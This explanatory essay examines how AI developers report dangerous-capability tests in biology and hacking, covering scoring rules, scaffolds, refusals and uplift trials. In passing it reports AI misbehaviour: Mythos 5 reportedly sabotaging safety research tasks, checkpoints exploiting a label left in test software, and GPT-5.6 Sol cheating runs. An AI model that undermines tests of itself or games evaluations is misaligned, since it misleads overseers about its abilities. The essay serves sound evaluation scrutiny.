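They counted 23 criteria, the most that can apply to one test once the alternatives for graders and baselines are merged. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight were fully met. The total of 16 makes the companies' reporting look better than it is, because it combines the best parts of all three reports. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, while another in the same report met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

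The companies often left out different things, even about the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have added the missing information in a line or two.

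None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company printed an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One redacted question would have helped, with little risk of revealing the test's contents. No company fully described its elicitation, perhaps because the details could help attackers or competitors.

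The third gap, and the most serious for anyone trying to judge a safety claim, was that no report specified a set of results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how many tests the model would have to fail or pass to change the overall verdict. OpenAI used thresholds internally as indications, and Reed and colleagues suggested that it share them.

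These companies were also among the most open, since Reed and colleagues chose comparatively detailed reports. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, shows how little some other companies published.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry tests | Hacking tests | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Results published | Results published | 36 |
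| OpenAI, o3 | Results published | Results published | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Results published | Results published | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Mentioned, no results | Mentioned, no results | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None reported | None reported | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None reported | None reported | No report found |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None reported | None reported | None listed |

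The table is more than a year old. Meta has since disclosed a risk category for Muse Spark, and reporting rules in California and the European Union may have changed what other companies publish. The table still helps show a bias in public criticism. Outsiders can find dozens of omissions in Anthropic's 2025 card because there is a card to search. xAI gave critics of Grok 3 almost nothing to score, but a developer's silence isn't evidence that its model is harmless.

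### Two biology tests in a 2026 card

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. The card gives some idea of what has changed. Two of its tests are useful to compare. The VCT was also in the 2025 reports, and Anthropic has a baseline of 57 people for the RNA design test. In the RNA test, the model gets a set of RNA sequences with scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and then designs new ones with high predicted scores. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provides the test and grades the results.

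The totals below are rough scores for both tests under the STREAM rubric. They include criteria that Anthropic met only in part, and another scorer's total for either test could easily differ by two or three.

| Group | Criteria that apply | Virology test | RNA design test | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 2 | 2 | An example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 3 | 2 | 2 | The number of virology questions |
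| Elicitation | 3 | 1 | 3 | The exact prompts |
| Model performance | 3 | 2 | 3 | The number of virology runs |
| Baseline | 3 | 1 | 2 | What the human participants could use |
| Interpretation (shared) | 5 | 2 | 2 | Results that would change the conclusion |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 14 | |

The RNA test is better reported, mainly because Anthropic describes the conditions. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and up to a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic also reports a variant in which the model had 24 hours and could study eight earlier attempts with their scores. It says it has added two measures since its earlier cards because they distinguish recent models better, but that its thresholds still use the old measures. This disclosure matters because a developer could make a model look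 weaker or stronger by changing measures without saying so.

The account of the RNA test still has gaps. Anthropic doesn't explain how Dyno knows the true score of a sequence that the model has just invented. It also doesn't say how Dyno recruited the 57 people, though in one place it calls them "candidates", which suggests a hiring test. The main chart leaves out every run that scored below the median human, so it doesn't show how often the model did badly. Anthropic admits the omission in the caption, and readers can count the missing dots because they know there were eight runs. The omission is probably not self-serving, since it makes the model look more capable, which works against Anthropic's argument that the model falls short of its upper threshold, CB-2.

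The card describes the virology test more briefly and refers readers to Anthropic's earlier cards for the details, which earns no credit under STREAM's single-document rule. It reports a score of 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221, but omits the number of experts, questions and runs.

Readers can't be sure which version of the model scored 0.58, because Anthropic doesn't label each score with the version that produced it. Anthropic writes that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but that statement may apply only to the summary it introduces. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that models tended to refuse the tests on known weapons, which include the VCT, so several of those scores come from an earlier version without safeguards.

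Labels can be wrong as well as missing. Two days after Anthropic published its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections. The two products have different safeguards, so the correction affects what the charts mean. Anyone listing what a card discloses should note the date of their copy and check the card's changelog.

Disclosure has improved somewhat since 2025. Anthropic now puts 95% confidence intervals on its VCT scores, which it didn't do for Opus 4, and the conditions of the RNA test are close to what STREAM requires. Anthropic is also more open about weak tests, and plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

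But Anthropic still gives no example question for either test. The model passed at least the lower threshold of "notable capability" on both parts of the RNA test, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Its reasons, which include weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, come mostly from expert red-teaming. Anthropic still doesn't say what results, from the tests or the red-teaming, would have led it to the opposite conclusion. One card from one developer can't show whether OpenAI and Google have made similar progress.

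### Results that outsiders can't repeat

A fully described test may still be impossible to repeat. Because the RNA sequences are unpublished, Anthropic has good reason to believe that no model has memorised the answers, but outsiders cannot run the test without Dyno's cooperation. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not allow others to replicate every result if the model version, the scaffold or the test itself is private.

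The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods and others on large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. The finding concerns headline results in general, not specifically those on dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

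CAISS found similar practices at the other companies. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Readers who only compare companies with each other would miss that change, so it helps to also compare each new card with the same developer's previous one.

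A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that poor reporting is the norm for AI benchmarks of all kinds. It covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the source omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders disclosed 16.6% of these settings and developers disclosed none.

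Ghosh and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations had published comparable scores, these differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Michael Riegler, who led the CAISS analysis, is one of the survey's many authors, so the two studies are not entirely independent, although they use different evidence.

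### A complete report can still mislead

STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if the tests or the risk assessment are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe. Larch could describe its 50 programs, its scaffold and its professionals in full, print the 13-point margin of error, and still conclude that its model is below professional level. The report would get full marks even though its numbers don't support that conclusion, but readers would have the information they need to dispute it.

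It gives less protection against a developer leaving out tests it ran, because scorers start from the tests in the report. If Larch ran ten tests and published only the four with reassuring results, each of the four could score perfectly. One criterion requires the developer to mention other important evidence behind its conclusion, but an outsider cannot tell whether Larch complied.

The total score can also mislead, because a report loses as many points for omitting a sample question as for not stating what would have overturned its conclusion. The second omission usually weakens a safety claim more, so readers will often learn more from which criteria a report fails than from its total.

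A checklist also doesn't record emphasis. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card includes a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it works against attempts to test its own behaviour. Simula reports that Anthropic placed this and other safety regressions under a reassuring headline, and that the CAISS researchers considered the placement the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. An inventory would mark Anthropic's number as disclosed, but readers would notice that it conflicts with the headline only if they compared the two.

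## Checking how the model was tested

A test score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and a developer can change the score by 30 points or more without changing the model. Developers disclose some of these conditions beside the result, some in a footnote, as with the missing sandbox in the Firefox test, and some only in a separate document.

### How many tries the model had

Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" contests, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A developer can report pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in one try, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k tries. If the model has a chance p of solving a task each time, and one try doesn't affect the next, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

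1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts scores 10% on it at pass@1, which allows one attempt, and 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% at pass@12, which counts the task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

Readers can't convert the average for a whole test in this way, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model has a 10% chance on every task, 12 tries raise its average from 10% to 72%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its average stays at 10% however many tries it gets. Real results tend to fall in between. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reports that the previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% at pass@1 and 71.4% at pass@5 on the UK AI Security Institute's expert hacking tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.4, five tries would have raised its score to nearly 98%. Because the card gives both figures, readers can infer that there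 were probably some tasks GPT-5.4 could hardly ever solve.

OpenAI has used several different rules for its hacking tests, even within one card.

| OpenAI card (2026) | Test | Tries behind each score |
|---|---|---|
| April, GPT-5.5 | Hacking contests | 12, taken from 16 runs |
| April, GPT-5.5 | CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 1, averaged over 3 runs |
| April, GPT-5.5 | Simulated networks | 16, with one success enough |
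| July, GPT-5.6 | New, harder hacking contests | Not stated in the text |
| July, GPT-5.6 | CVE-Bench | 1, averaged over 3 runs |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | 5, with one full success enough |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 1 and 4, both reported |

For the April contests, OpenAI recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run). This could mean that it picked the best 12 of the 16 runs. If the model succeeded only once in 16 runs, a random 12 would include that success three-quarters of the time, while the best 12 always would. The score would then be equivalent to pass@16, and the task with a 10% success rate would count as 81%. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score is 96.7% on 63 contests. That isn't a whole number of contests, so the score is presumably an average, but the text doesn't explain what OpenAI averaged.

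GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks, or 93%, under a rule that counted one success in 16 tries as a pass. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the same model on its own simulated company network, the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The institute reported this as one in ten, but OpenAI's rule would have counted it as a pass.

Whether pass@1 or a measure that allows more attempts is better depends on the attacker. Someone who can practise on their own copy of a program needs only one success and can ignore the failures, so pass@12 or pass@16 is a better guide to the risk. On a monitored network, eleven failed attempts may give the attacker away. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, which is that defenders look for repeated attempts.

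The number of attempts a model is allowed also differs between organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers about fifteen hacking tests. Most of the scores were pass@1, but OpenAI's contests used pass@12 and Anthropic's test on financial programs used pass@8. Mythos Preview's 100% on the Anthropic test is therefore hard to compare with another organisation's pass@1 score.

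### How the questions were marked

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and testers have used it in two formats. In one, the model picks a single right answer. In the other, it must select every true statement and no false ones from a list of four to ten to get credit. Guessing works much better in the first format. With four options, a random guess is right one time in 4 in the first format but one time in 15 in the second, because there are 15 possible combinations of true statements.

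OpenAI used the single-answer format in spring 2025 and reported 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, and Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier format had hidden a real gain, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it allowed. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole drop from 59% to 44%. But both models answered the same questions in each test, so their scores within each test can still be compared.

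OpenAI has since switched to the harder format, in which o3 scored 44%, and in July 2026 it reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing that result with o3's 59% from the single-answer format would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had become worse at virology in a year. The virologists' average of 22.1% also comes from the harder format, so comparing it with a model's single-answer score will always make the model look too good. Readers can look for "single select" or "multiple response" in the description of the test, and check that the people and the model faced the same format.

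### Which version of the model took the test

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two performed about equally in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on the expert tasks. Some people cited such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

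Epoch AI found that two different models had been called Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint that Anthropic's Glasswing partners never used, and the other was the much stronger version they received on 7 April. Some of the published tests had used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw no difference between the two weren't necessarily wrong. When the institute later tested the April version, it completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed that attack. The April version is also clearly ahead on Epoch AI's pooled index of hacking tests.

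Each score should have a version or date. This matters most for results from outside testers, who often test a pre-release checkpoint. SecureBio tested two such checkpoints of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that they differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests.

### Scaffold and computing budget

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, doesn't test a dangerous capability, but it has produced an unusually clear public measurement of how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two launch-day results from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a second scaffold, which uses OpenAI's features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

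Each figure is Astra's best score on that scaffold, but the two come from different reasoning settings. When both are set to "high", the gap is wider: 54.8% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on the second. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second scaffold, well above its best result on the standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

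OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stresses the higher score, giving 99.9% in its opening paragraph and again in the results table, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol has 7.8%. Astra's 62.7% on the standard scaffold appears in neither place. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own scaffold, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. On the standard scaffold, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. TNW's headline overstates the scaffold's role, because OpenAI's scaffold helped Astra keep its earlier work but didn't solve any puzzles for it.

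ARC Prize defends using both scaffolds, on the grounds that the standard one allows a fair comparison between companies and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The test with the developer's tools is more relevant to a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the standard scaffold.

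Testers also limit how long a model can work, in hours, turns or tokens. On a new set of browser flaws, OpenAI lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%, a sevenfold lead. According to another footnote, Sol was hitting a 300-turn limit and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. That score reduces Astra's lead to a little over threefold.

Long time limits can matter even more for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no expert advice. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. With the six-hour limit that OpenAI had used on ExploitGym in July, the test would have recorded a failure.

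### Refusals and safeguards

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI's threshold on this test is 80%, so whether Astra crosses it depends on how refusals are scored. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, also over the threshold. OpenAI treats the adjusted score of 90% as a cautious upper bound.

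A chart can mislead when it mixes the two kinds of score. In the July card's chart for the same test, GPT-5.4 appears far behind the newer models. OpenAI explains in the text that GPT-5.4's bar isn't adjusted for refusals and that its adjusted score was 83.8%, compared with 84.1% for the best of the new models. SecureBio uses a third method, which leaves refused questions out of the total. Its virology score for a pre-release version of Astra was 57.8%, while OpenAI's were 55.78% before adjustment and 63.11% after.

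Developers can avoid most of this by testing a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart such a version of GPT-5.5. Scores from these tests measure what the model can do rather than what customers can get from it, so readers need to know which version was tested. Astra's published hacking scores come from tests without the production safeguards, while the released product refuses to write working attacks. In the launch post's table, OpenAI also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, but according to a footnote, the score belongs to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. The table is therefore a poor guide to what the public can do with Fable.

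### Memorised answers and saturated tests

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. OpenAI announced Astra's score of 100% in the opening paragraph of the launch post, but warns in the system card that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to build an attack on the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled.

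To avoid this problem, OpenAI assembled 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 39.0% on them. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100%, because the new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may not allow a full attack. Still, 39.0% is the better guide to how Astra would handle a flaw it hasn't seen. Readers can often spot the risk that a model has memorized the answers by comparing the age of the test questions with the model's training cutoff.

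Keeping test questions private helps, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. In one unpublished biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told that only one did. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some checkpoints had inferred this from a label left in the test software. OpenAI is retiring the test. Outright cheating is even harder to score, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

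A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, a second reason GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike is that many of the first tests people used to compare them were nearly saturated. A saturated test also can't show that a model lacks some higher level of skill, just as a school arithmetic test can't show that someone isn't a mathematician.

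The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the software flaws in the benchmark can lead to a full attack. If the true maximum is about 65%, Astra's score of 42.4% means it solved around two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, which is sensible but breaks the trend that outsiders were following. OpenAI introduced new contests in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol immediately scored 96.7%, and had retired them by the Astra card in September. It had chosen these contests because an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. This made the set harder, but it also guaranteed that GPT-5.3-Codex would look weak next to any newer model. For two biology tests that it is dropping, OpenAI more helpfully reported the old results one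 last time alongside those from the new tests.

### When an older model's score changes

Readers who suspect that a test has changed can look up how an older model scored in its own card. Released models don't change much, so if the older model's score is different in the new card, the test conditions probably are too. (OpenAI does warn that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models.)

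In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on the UK institute's expert tasks at pass@1 (one try per task). In July, it reported the same model's score as 85.0%, without stating the number of tries. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.0%, an improvement of 28 or 10 points depending on which GPT-5.5 score is used as the baseline.

Sol's own scores then rose in the same way. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, has a set of challenges called FrontierCyber in which models look for unknown flaws in real products. According to the July card, Sol succeeded on 5% of the hard challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts Sol at 17% and Astra at 39%. Astra's success rate is therefore nearly eight times Sol's if we use the July score, but a little over twice Sol's if we use Irregular's. The set had grown from 197 challenges to 226, which may explain part of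 the change in Sol's score. The comparison in Irregular's post is safer because one organisation reported both scores together. Even scores reported together aren't guaranteed to be comparable, as the 300-turn limit on Sol shows.

### How hard the testers should try

A model looks more capable and less safe under heavy elicitation than under weak elicitation. Either can be the right choice. Larch's model found 20 flaws from a plain request, and Larch could publish that number as a fair estimate of what a casual user would get. But it would be a poor basis for claiming that the model can't help a serious attacker.

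The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, draws a similar distinction in its guidance, *Best Practice*. Testers who want to compare how models respond to a prompt should keep the prompt and settings the same. Those who want to know what a model is capable of may need to adapt both to each model, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. In both cases, testers should mark all the answers by the same rules and record what they tried.

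OpenAI tried hard to get attacks out of GPT-5.5 before ruling out that it had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget and automatic checks on its progress, but the model produced no working attack of the highest severity against well-protected software in its standard configuration. This is much better evidence than a low score on a quick test, but it is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

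Trying hard can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose Larch builds 20 different scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 62%. On a test of 50 programs, luck will typically move each result by about 7 points. If luck affects each result independently, the best of the 20 will score around 75%. Larch could then report that its model beats the professionals' 70%, when it has only picked the luckiest run.

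Using the same tasks for tuning and for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As a starting point, the Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for a final test. With only 50 programs, Larch would have 10 to 15 left, and the margin of error on its final score would be 25 to 30 points. Larch would need a much bigger test to both tune thoroughly and report a reliable score.

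## Judging claims about biological and chemical weapons

Even after testing its model carefully, a developer has to decide what the scores mean. For hacking, it can partly do this by letting the model attack a practice system. It can't run a similar test for weapons, because nobody can legally or safely ask people to try to make a biological weapon. Developers instead use substitutes, such as written exams, trials in which people plan or practise related work, and expert opinion. Every conclusion then depends on an argument about how the substitute relates to the ability to make a weapon, and readers can check much of that argument without knowing any biology.

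### Three verdicts

A card can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that the model has it, or that the developer couldn't tell and added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

To rule out a capability, a developer needs to show that its model, even when testers try hard to get a high score, fails a test that any model with the capability would pass. Suppose Larch assumes that a model can't guide a novice through making a known weapon unless it can answer basic questions about laboratory work. If Larch's model does no better than chance on those questions, with good prompts and no safeguards, Larch has a strong argument that the model lacks the capability. If the model scores 90%, that argument fails, though the score alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

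To show that a model has the capability, Larch would need evidence that people do much better with the model than without it on work that closely resembles the dangerous task. A successful trial with a harmless substitute is weaker evidence than a working attack is in hacking, because the real task may include a step that the substitute left out.

It is hard to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, so developers often apply stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called ASL-3. A precautionary decision requires less evidence about the model than a firm conclusion either way, but more evidence that the safeguards work. The developer should still explain which results kept it from ruling the capability out, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model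 is close to the threshold or far beyond it.

The wording of a verdict often shows whether it is a claim about the model or a decision about how to handle it. *Section 2*, part of an online guide to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic's policy had by then moved away from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk. *Section 2* lists CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, as "likely crossed", which is a hedged claim about the model. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it treats the model "as having" CB-1 capabilities. That is a decision about how to handle the model, and someone who quotes it as an admission that Claude can help make known weapons is claiming more than Anthropic did.

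### Adding the experts to the chart

Google DeepMind's spring 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests and compared them only with the scores of other Gemini models. Its chart showed that the new model did somewhat better on each test, as one would expect, but it did not show whether any of the models was dangerous.

Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human scores that other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's numbers were the same in both charts, but a reader of the second would be much more worried.

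Reed and colleagues point out that the new chart has its own flaw: the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better by comparison. Gemini still matched or beat the experts on the other five tests. The human scores also come from several studies, whose participants may have differed in skill and effort.

Reed and colleagues describe performance below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't clearly below expert level on any of the six tests, so these scores can't support a claim that it lacked dangerous knowledge. Google's conclusion may still have been right, since a model can do well on multiple-choice questions while giving poor advice over weeks of work. Google also had experts probe the model in a more open-ended way, but it published only the multiple-choice results, so readers couldn't see the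 evidence that could have justified its conclusion.

Anyone can repeat this exercise on a new card. If the card leaves out the human score for a test, a reader can often find it in the paper that introduced the test.

### Do strong scores need an explanation?

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, made a more general complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). He mainly argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong scores and said that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion.

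OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the results looked more like evidence that o3 had already crossed it. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise, or what score would have led it to decide that o3 had crossed the threshold.

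Google's explanation was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or stronger than an expert but safe anyway. The comparison with human experts makes the first claim, which is about test scores, hard to defend. To support the second, Google would need to explain what a novice with access to an expert's knowledge would still lack.

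Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, but it judged Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, to be below the threshold. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman points out, this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. If Opus 4 were far above the threshold, a somewhat weaker model could be above it too.

He also found that Anthropic had cited a test it had earlier discounted. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, Anthropic had said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was no longer a valid way to rule out danger because the model's scores were too close to the maximum. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that its models scored below the threshold on this test but didn't mention the earlier warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this, but it didn't give one. Readers could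 only have found the problem by comparing the two cards.

Stein-Perlman thinks the companies also test too weakly. He cites hacking tests on which the score of Meta's model rose from 5% to 100% once other researchers gave it better tools and prompts. Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous turned out to be true, but the company's tests had not justified it.

Commenters on his post disagree about whether tests overstate or understate what models can do. Noosphere89 defends the very high standards for calling a model dangerous. The tests are short, and they don't require a model to remember what happened over a long project or to keep learning from it. If much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness comes from lacking those abilities, a model can beat experts on an exam and still be of little use to a would-be attacker. Weak elicitation would also matter less, because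 even a perfect score would prove little. sanxiyn makes the opposite point about hacking, saying that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked the skill.

Noosphere89's reply defends a high threshold well, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold unexplained. If exam scores are nearly worthless as evidence of either danger or safety, a company that relies on them needs to say what other evidence it has. Noosphere89 accepts much of this, calls Anthropic's lack of transparency a problem, and can't see why one Claude 4 model should count as dangerous and the other not. A test has to be quite precise to separate two similar models, and the reply's premise is that these tests are imprecise.

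Stein-Perlman is unsure how much this matters, since he doesn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. Opus 4 is some evidence against that view, because Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it couldn't rule the capability out. He mainly wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he says "should be easy".

### A trial and its threshold

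Other tests measure uplift. Anthropic ran about ten kinds of biology test on Opus 4, including a weapons-acquisition trial. Such a trial usually produces an uplift factor, which is the average score of people who planned with the model's help divided by the average score of those who planned without it. The developer then compares this factor with a threshold.

An uplift factor can look far more precise than it is. Suppose Larch runs a planning trial with ten people in each group, and experts mark the plans out of 100. The group without the model averages 30 and the group with it averages 60, so the uplift factor is 2. If individual marks in each group typically vary by about 20 points, the 95% range for the factor is roughly 1.3 to 3.2. If Larch's threshold is 2.5, the trial can't show whether the model is above or below it. Larch could still truthfully write that "measured uplift was below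 our threshold".

The threshold needs as much scrutiny as the result. Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds absurd for two of Anthropic's Claude 4 tests, including the uplift trial. A threshold set as a ratio can be impossible to reach. If Larch's unaided group averages 30 out of 100 and Larch sets the danger line at four times that, the group with the model would need 120 out of 100 to cross it. Readers can check for this by multiplying the unaided group's average by the threshold ratio and seeing whether the product exceeds the maximum score.

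Even a threshold that a model could reach needs a justification. A plan that earns twice the marks isn't twice as likely to work, because one mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan. To justify a threshold of 2.5 rather than 1.5 or 5, Larch would have to explain how marks relate to the chance of a real attack and how much extra risk it considers acceptable, which is a value judgement that no trial can settle.

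### What happened in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the research organisation Active Site, tested whether people get more done in a laboratory with AI. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used harmless materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

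The trial is an unusually direct check on the 2025 reports because the participants used OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4 models without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. These models had matched or beaten experts on written tests.

Hong and colleagues decided beforehand that the main result would be the share of people who completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A developer that wanted to reassure readers could easily report this as "AI gave novices no help with virus work", and would be quoting the study's main result correctly.

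But very few people finished in either group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. If AI really did double the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial with so few successes would detect that effect only 36% of the time, according to Hong and colleagues.

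Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and the subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Those forecasts greatly underestimated how hard the work is and probably overestimated the effect of AI.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, they estimate that success is 1.3 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). Since 6.6% of participants without AI finished these tasks, that range corresponds to a completion rate with AI between just under 5% and just over 15%.

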